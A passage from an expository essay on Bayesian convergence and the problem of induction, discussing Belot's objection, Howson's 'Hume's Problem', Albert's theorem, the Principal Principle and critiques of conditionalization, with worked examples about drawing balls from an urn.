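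Any finite string of digits could be the start of a periodic sequence or of one that never repeats. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever digits the person has seen so far, some further digits would bring the probability that the sequence is periodic to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2. Someone who knew the prior could keep the person changing their mind forever by alternating between digits that raise the probability to at least 1/2 and digits that lower it below 1/2.

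Sequences like this are typical in the topological sense. Suppose two players take turns adding a block of digits, of any length, to a growing string. A set of infinite sequences is typical if the second player can ensure that the resulting sequence belongs to it, whatever the first player does. The second player can make an open-minded prior fail by adding digits at every turn that raise the probability to at least 1/2 and then lower it again. An open-minded person therefore fails on typical sequences, but their prior gives the set of those sequences probability zero.

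Belot acknowledges that open-minded methods that don't use probability also fail on typical sequences. He objects instead that Bayesians aren't allowed to think they might fail. They can choose a different prior that succeeds on some of these sequences, but it will fail on others and give those probability zero too.

A Bayesian could answer that open-minded priors are irrational. Belot finds this implausible and gives the example of someone who studies Saturn's moon Hyperion and doesn't know whether its motion is chaotic or periodic. Chaotic motion can look periodic for a long time, and periodic motion can be very complicated. It is hard to see why rationality would require this person to think some finite record of the motion could settle the question for good.

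### Replies to Belot

Simon Huttegger replied in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that we should understand convergence in terms of large but finite numbers of observations. The theorem implies that, after enough observations, a person will very probably be close to the truth, but at any finite stage they can still assign a positive probability to being far from it. This seems a reasonable way to read the theorem, though it doesn't remove the certainty about the infinite sequence that Belot objects to.

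Jessi Cisewski and colleagues question whether topology is a good guide to what a modest person should believe. In a topologically typical sequence, the proportion of 1s never converges. On every turn, the second player can add enough 0s to bring it close to 0, then enough 1s to bring it close to 1. If modesty meant taking typical sequences to be probable, a modest person would need an extreme opinion about long-run frequencies before seeing any data. Cisewski and colleagues suggest instead that modest people should let new facts resolve their disputes.

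Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this reply attributes too strong a condition to Belot. They compare his objection with de Finetti's argument about countable additivity. De Finetti thought that rationality permits people to violate countable additivity, not that it requires them to. Likewise, Belot can hold that people may, but need not, give some probability to failure. On this reading, showing that topological typicality would be a bad guide for everyone doesn't defeat his objection.

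Adam Elga replied in 2016 by giving up countable additivity. Suppose a person gives probability 1/2 to the law and 1/2 to a departure from it at some point, but zero to a departure at any particular observation. The zeros add up to zero instead of 1/2, so the prior isn't countably additive, though it obeys the ordinary axioms for finite lists of possibilities. No number of successful observations will change the law's posterior from 1/2, so the person never becomes confident that the law is true.

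*Deceptive Credences* (2020) disputes whether this kind of prior is modest. It shows that the priors used in such replies can be deceptive, which in the extreme case means that more evidence leads a person towards certainty in something false. Elga's approach lets a Bayesian admit that they might fail, but they can then no longer rely on the general convergence theorem to show that evidence will overcome a bad prior.

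### Merging and randomness

A result that holds "almost surely" can fail for some streams of data. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) identifies these exceptions for weak merging, which concerns only predictions of the next observation. The paper covers priors that a computer program can calculate and that give every finite sequence of 0s and 1s a positive probability.

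Their answer uses a definition of randomness that the mathematician Per Martin-Löf introduced in 1966. A statistical test specifies smaller and smaller sets of suspicious sequences. A program can list the finite strings that define each set, and the prior gives the nth set a probability of at most 1/2^n. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set, and it is random for that prior if it fails no such test. For a fair coin, the nth set in one test contains all sequences that start with n heads. The all-heads sequence belongs to every set, so it isn't random.

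To measure how far apart two predictions are, the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one person gives the next 1 a probability of p and another gives it q, the divergence of the second prediction from the first is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The main theorem is that a stream is random for a prior exactly when these divergences have a finite sum along the stream for every computable prior sufficiently close to that one. A finite sum is a stronger requirement than convergence of the predictions, because it also limits how slowly they can converge. Dora and Emil meet this requirement whenever the proportion of heads settles between 0 and 1, since their divergences then shrink in proportion to 1/n².

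Two priors are sufficiently close if the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to the first n observations stays below some fixed bound as n grows. The expectation is calculated using the first prior's probabilities. For Dora compared with Emil, the expected logarithm never exceeds about 21.7, but for Dora compared with Boris it grows without limit. If the smallest such bound is also computable, the theorem gives a slightly weaker notion called Schnorr randomness.

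The older theorems show that the exceptions have probability zero, while this one identifies them as the data streams that fail some computable test based on the person's own prior. Huttegger and colleagues interpret these tests as a precise form of the person's inductive assumptions. If the data satisfy all of them, the person's predictions will merge with those of everyone whose prior is close enough to theirs.

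The theorem still requires people to start with similar priors, and its condition is stronger than absolute continuity. Randomness also depends on the prior. An all-white stream of balls isn't random for Anna, just as an all-heads stream isn't random for a fair coin. But the all-white stream is random for someone whose computable prior gives a positive probability to all the balls being white.

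## Is there a logic of induction if the priors cannot be justified?

Anyone who has to act on finite evidence depends on a prior, and neither logic nor symmetry singles one out. Howson accepts this but still thinks the problem of induction has a solution. In *Hume's Problem*, he argues that Hume was right that no sound reasoning leads from observations alone to conclusions about the unobserved. He also argues that there are sound inductive inferences, and that the axioms of probability are their logic.

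These claims are compatible because, as Howson explains on page 2, a sound inductive inference needs an assumption in addition to the data. The assumption gives more weight to some of the possibilities that fit the data than to others. For a Bayesian, this assumption is a prior. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from the prior and the data, but it can't justify the prior.

Howson compares induction with deduction. If all swans are white and the bird on the lake is a swan, then the bird is white. The argument is good even if some swans are black, because logicians judge only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Howson calls such an argument "sound", though many logicians would call it "valid". Induction works the same way, he writes on page 239: "you must put synthetic judgements in to get synthetic judgements out". A synthetic judgement is one that logic alone can't establish.

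Howson accepts that scientific theories may well be true and that the assumptions people habitually make may be reliable. He denies only that anyone can show this without making further assumptions of the same kind, and he doesn't conclude that people should distrust science.

### Probability as a logic of consistency

Howson credits Ramsey with the idea that probability is a kind of logic. Ramsey described the laws of probability as laws of consistency for partial beliefs. Howson develops the idea by starting with bets, such as a ticket that pays £1 if a certain proposition is true. The price that a person thinks favours neither buyer nor seller measures their degree of belief in the proposition.

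Suppose someone thinks 30p is a fair price for a ticket on a ball being red and 20p is fair for a ticket on its being green. The ball can't be both, so holding both tickets amounts to holding one ticket on "red or green", which should cost 50p. Someone who also thinks 60p is fair for that ticket has put two prices on the same bet. Bruno de Finetti pointed out that an opponent could exploit such prices to guarantee a profit. Howson thinks the possible loss matters less than the inconsistency behind it, which he compares to calling a sentence both true and false.

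Howson then proves that a person's prices are consistent exactly when they obey the probability axioms, including countable additivity. The proof assumes that when fair bets combine to make another bet, the resulting price is fair too. Howson finds this assumption natural and compares it to the way logicians extend truth from simple sentences to compound ones, but someone who rejected it need not accept the result.

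The theorem also implies that the axioms are complete, so no further rule for choosing priors belongs to logic. A person who ignores the principle of indifference or a preference for simple hypotheses isn't inconsistent, however attractive those rules may be. Anna and Boris, who gave different probabilities for the tenth ball after hearing that the first nine were white, have both reasoned soundly from different premises.

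### An apparent refutation of Hume

In chapter 4, Howson presents the best case he can find against his own view. Let H be a law that predicts an observation E. Because H entails E, the probability of both being true is just the probability of H, and the definition of conditional probability gives

P(H | E) = P(H)/P(E)

If H has a positive prior and E wasn't already certain, dividing by P(E) raises the probability of H, so every successful prediction supports the law.

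Anyone who gives the law a positive prior must also come to expect its next instance as its predictions succeed. The prior probability that the first n predictions all succeed is the product of n predictive probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier predictions succeeded. The product can't fall below the prior probability of the law, since the law entails all n successes. If the predictive probabilities didn't approach 1, the product would shrink to zero.

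Suppose the law has a prior of 0.01. In an unbroken run of successes, at most six predictions can have a probability of 1/2 or less, because seven would bring the product of the probabilities down to 1/128 or lower, which is less than the prior. At most 43 can have a probability of 0.9 or less.

Gita, for example, gives probability 0.01 to the law that every ball in an endless supply is white, and 0.99 to Boris's view that the draws are like tosses of a fair coin.

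| White draws so far, no black | Gita's probability for the law | Gita's probability that the next ball is white |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.510 |
| 6 | 0.393 | 0.696 |
| 9 | 0.838 | 0.919 |
| 15 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Gita started out almost certain that the law was false, and fifteen draws have made her almost certain that it is true. She needed only the probability axioms, conditionalization and a refusal to rule the law out. That refusal sounds like open-mindedness, which hardly seems to need a justification. If this is all that induction requires, Hume seems to have been wrong.

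### Too many possible futures

Howson answers that nobody can be open-minded about everything. Of all the endless sequences of white and black balls that Gita might see, no more than 100 can have a probability of 1/100 or more, since the probabilities of incompatible possibilities can't add up to more than 1. Likewise, no more than 1,000 can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, and so on. All the sequences with positive probability therefore fit in a numbered list.

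But no such list can include every sequence. Writing 1 for white and 0 for black turns each sequence into the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are too many of these numbers to list. Every prior therefore gives probability zero to nearly all sequences. Someone has to choose which ones get more than zero, and Howson identifies this choice as the inductive assumption that Hume said would be there.

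Hugo gives probability 0.01 to a grue-type hypothesis instead of Gita's law. On his hypothesis, the first nine balls are white and all the later ones are black. He gives the remaining 0.99 to Boris's view. After nine white draws, his probability for the grue-type hypothesis has risen to 0.838, as Gita's did for her law, but he gives a probability of only 0.081 to the tenth ball being white. The theorem supports Hugo's hypothesis as readily as Gita's because each of them gave a positive prior to only one particular sequence.

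A defender of the refutation could reply that most of these sequences have no pattern and nobody could describe them. The sequences that a computer program can generate can be listed, so a person could give each a positive prior. Howson objects that mathematicians and statisticians routinely work with spaces of possibilities too large to list, and that restricting the language doesn't eliminate the other possibilities. Even without this objection, the reply would not help much, because someone who gives positive priors to both Gita's law and Hugo's hypothesis still has to decide how much to give each, and nine white draws won't change the ratio.

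Another suggestion is to give the remaining sequences infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Howson shows that a law with an infinitesimal prior P(H) still has an infinitesimal probability after any finite run of successes E, as long as P(E) is an ordinary positive number. The law's new probability is P(H)/P(E), and an infinitesimal divided by an ordinary positive number is still infinitesimal.

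Karl Popper, by contrast, argued that a purely logical probability must treat observations as independent, since any dependence between them would amount to a principle of induction. This would make Boris's prior the neutral one. Howson replies that independence is also a substantive claim. If logic can't establish that drawing one white ball makes another more likely, it can't establish that the first draw leaves that probability unchanged either.

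### Albert's theorem

The economist Max Albert proved a result that seems to make matters worse. As Howson presents it on page 207, if the hypothesis space includes every endless sequence of 0s and 1s, a person can respond to past data with any predictions and remain coherent, because some prior will produce those predictions by conditionalization.

Irene can easily construct such a prior by reversing Anna's predictions. She always gives white the probability that Anna gives black, which is (n − r + 1)/(n + 2) when r of the first n balls are white. Her prior for any sequence is the product of her predictive probabilities along it. Two white balls in a row get 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, and nine get 1 in 3,628,800. The probabilities for all sequences of a given length add up to 1, and the probability of each sequence equals the sum of the probabilities of the two sequences that extend it by one ball.

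After nine white balls, Irene gives a probability of 1/11 to the tenth being white. Clara gave the same answer because of what she knew about the urn, but Irene has no such knowledge. She has just seen a result she had considered nearly impossible, yet her prior leads her to expect a black ball even more strongly than before.

Albert concluded that Bayesianism is empty, even as an account of how rational people should behave. Howson answers that a theory can depend on its inputs without being empty. Newton's laws, for instance, are compatible with countless orbits, so astronomers need a planet's position and velocity to predict where it will go. Howson thinks priors play the same role as these initial conditions. Once a person has fixed their priors, the axioms determine a great deal.

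The comparison answers the objection that the theory has no content, but it doesn't give Albert what he wanted, a reason to prefer Anna's predictions to Irene's. Astronomers can check a planet's starting position with a telescope. Offering Irene bets could reveal her prior, but that would tell us only what she believes. Howson accepts this limitation and thinks Hume proved that no theory could overcome it.

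Albert also asked what a person gains by being coherent. Deductive consistency has an obvious purpose, since an inconsistent theory can't be true, but he saw no similar benefit in obeying the probability axioms. Howson points out that inconsistent theories can have many true consequences, but this doesn't make the theories true, so it seems to miss Albert's point. Howson's better reply is that incoherent people disagree with themselves about how probable something is.

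In *What If the Principle of Induction Is Normative?* (2010), Daniel Steel tried to justify induction as a means of reaching the truth. He used formal learning theory, which studies whether a method is guaranteed to settle on the truth eventually, on every sequence of data that a person's background knowledge allows. Steel argued that in simple cases a method has this guarantee only if it follows a principle of induction. The guarantee puts no limit on how long the method may take, and it depends on which sequences the background knowledge rules out. Howson replied in *No Answer to Hume* (2011) that formal learning theory can't escape Hume's charge of begging the question, and Steel defended his approach the same year.

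### Unjustified premises

Even if Howson has found a logic of induction, it may not be enough to solve Hume's problem. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey considered and rejected conditionalization as a way of reaching the truth. He argued that a posterior is justified only if the prior was, an argument de Canson (2025) traces through later writers in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*. Ramsey thought it meaningless to ask whether a prior with no evidence behind it is justified.

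Samir Okasha made a similar objection in 2005. Conditionalization fixes the posterior only for someone who already has a prior, and Bayesians require nothing of that prior except coherence. Marc Lange added in 2011 that even a proof that rationality requires conditionalization would fall far short of justifying induction, because we would also need to know which priors are acceptable.

Ramsey's objection is awkward for Howson, who describes his book as an elaboration of Hume and Ramsey. De Canson explains that Ramsey divided logic into a smaller logic of consistency, which includes the probability axioms, and a larger logic of discovery. For the larger logic, Ramsey looked to habits of thought that mostly lead to true beliefs, such as matching one's degree of belief to an observed frequency. Howson can therefore cite Ramsey for the claim that probability is a logic, but not for the claim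 that it is a logic of induction.

Howson agrees with these critics that logic can't justify the prior, but he disagrees about what a solution has to do. They want to know whether people's beliefs about the unobserved are justified, while he wants to know which inferences are sound. De Canson strengthens Howson's position with an idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that inquiry can't begin with complete doubt. In Peirce's view, people start with many beliefs they can't set aside at will, and they need a reason only to change them.

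This is a reasonable description of how people think, and it explains why someone might reason from a prior they haven't justified. But it applies to Irene as well as Anna. If both may start from whatever prior they happen to have, Irene needs no justification for expecting a black ball. A reader who hoped to learn why her expectation is a mistake will side with Okasha and Lange.

### The Principal Principle

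Strevens (2004), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, argues that Bayesians usually rely on more than the axioms and the prior. They also use what David Lewis called the Principal Principle, which ties beliefs to chances and so constrains what people can learn from evidence. For example, if a person supposes that the chance of heads is 0.7, and has no other relevant information, their probability for heads on that supposition should be 0.7.

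Statisticians use the principle whenever they calculate how probable a given chance makes some data. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, a chance of 0.7 makes the observed sequence about 3,700 times as probable as a chance of 0.5 does. Someone who began with equal probabilities for these two chances will now strongly favour 0.7. The axioms alone don't require this. A person could coherently give heads a probability of 0.3 on the supposition that its chance is 0.7, and the same tosses would then lead them to favour 0.5.

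Howson himself defends the principle in his final chapter. He takes the chance of an outcome to be the proportion of times it would occur in a certain kind of random sequence that went on forever. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 and someone regards 50p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. If they trade at that price on every toss, the buyer's average gain approaches 20p per ticket, so the price wasn't fair. On this view, the principle follows from the idea of a fair bet and the meaning of "chance". The argument is less convincing for a single toss, because the proportion of heads in an endless series doesn't constrain any one result.

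Strevens agrees with Howson that the Bayesian machinery alone doesn't determine how people should learn from experience. The Principal Principle explains why people who are unsure of a chance tend to follow frequencies, but it doesn't solve Hume's problem. Boris can accept the principle and still ignore 70 heads in 100 tosses, because he is already certain of the chance. A person also has to believe that the tosses have a stable chance, and on Howson's definition this is a claim about infinitely many tosses that nobody has seen.

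### Does the rule endorse the prior?

De Canson argues that Howson's project fails even if we accept his narrower question. The argument depends on the difference between two readings of a requirement, which is easiest to see in a deductive case. Suppose someone believes that all swans are white and that the bird in front of them is a swan. On a narrow-scope reading, logic requires them to believe that the bird is white, even if it is plainly black. On a wide-scope reading, logic forbids them only from holding both beliefs while denying that the bird is white, so they can comply by giving up one of the beliefs.

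Conditionalization has the same two readings:

- **Narrow scope:** if a person has a certain prior and learns E, they ought to adopt that prior's probabilities given E.
- **Wide scope:** a person ought not to combine a certain prior with any posterior other than its probabilities given E.

According to the narrow-scope rule, Irene ought to expect a black ball after nine white ones. The wide-scope rule forbids her from combining her prior with a posterior that doesn't fit it, but it doesn't imply that she ought to have the posterior that fits. De Canson thinks Howson needs the narrow-scope rule, because a rule of inference should specify what to conclude from the premises a person actually has.

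However, the narrow-scope rule is conservative. It requires people to discard whatever conflicts with the new evidence and keep the rest of their prior unchanged. De Canson asks why anyone should stay as close as possible to a prior that has no justification. Preserving the prior makes sense only if it deserves to be preserved, so nobody can justify the rule without justifying the prior.

One of the main arguments for the narrow-scope rule illustrates the problem. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that people who plan to conditionalize expect their posteriors to be more accurate than any other plan would make them. But those people calculate this expectation with their own priors. If Irene's prior has no authority, neither does her expectation that conditionalizing on it will serve her well.

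De Canson concludes that Howson must either find a justification for priors or give up conditionalization as the logic of induction. This seems right about the narrow-scope rule, but it is less clear that Howson relied on that rule. De Canson acknowledges that the reconstruction goes beyond what Howson claimed.

### When conditionalization is valid

In chapter 7, Howson denies that conditionalization is a generally valid rule. His counterexample involves someone who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 but fears that something, such as a mind-altering drug, will shake this confidence. Let E be the proposition that tomorrow their probability for 2 + 2 = 4 will be 0.5. Because they are certain of the sum today, their probability for it given E is 1. If they learn E tomorrow by noticing that their confidence has dropped to 0.5, conditionalization requires them to be certain of the sum, which would make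 E false.

Howson explains on page 139 when the rule does hold. Write P for the old probabilities and Q for the new ones. If a person becomes certain of E, and learning E doesn't change the probability they give H on the supposition that E is true, then

Q(H) = Q(H | E) = P(H | E)

The first step follows from the axioms because Q(E) = 1, and the second restates the assumption that the conditional probability hasn't changed. Howson again compares this with deduction. Someone who accepts "if A then B" and later learns that A is true can infer B, provided they still accept the conditional. They might reject it instead.

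Paul Teller, who attributed the argument to David Lewis, had shown that a bettor can guarantee a profit against anyone who announces a plan to update in some other way. Howson replies that the profit comes from combining bets made at different times. A person who calls a sentence true on Monday and false on Tuesday has changed their mind but hasn't contradicted themselves on either day. He thinks the same goes for probabilities.

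Howson requires only that the beliefs a person holds at any one time fit together. His requirement is therefore weaker than wide-scope conditionalization, which relates a person's later posterior to their earlier prior. Both requirements avoid de Canson's objection, since forbidding a combination of beliefs doesn't endorse any of them. They also preserve the comparison with deduction, which likewise leaves people free to abandon a premise when they dislike the conclusion.

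But neither requirement determines which posterior a person ought to adopt. Before the draws began, Anna gave a probability of 10/11 to the tenth ball being white, given that the first nine were white. On Howson's view, she would be inconsistent if she kept that conditional probability, became certain of the nine white draws, and still gave the tenth a probability of 1/2. But she could change the conditional probability to 1/2 as she heard the ninth call without breaking any rule of logic. To learn from the nine white balls, she needs a suitable prior and must also keep its conditional probabilities as the evidence comes in.
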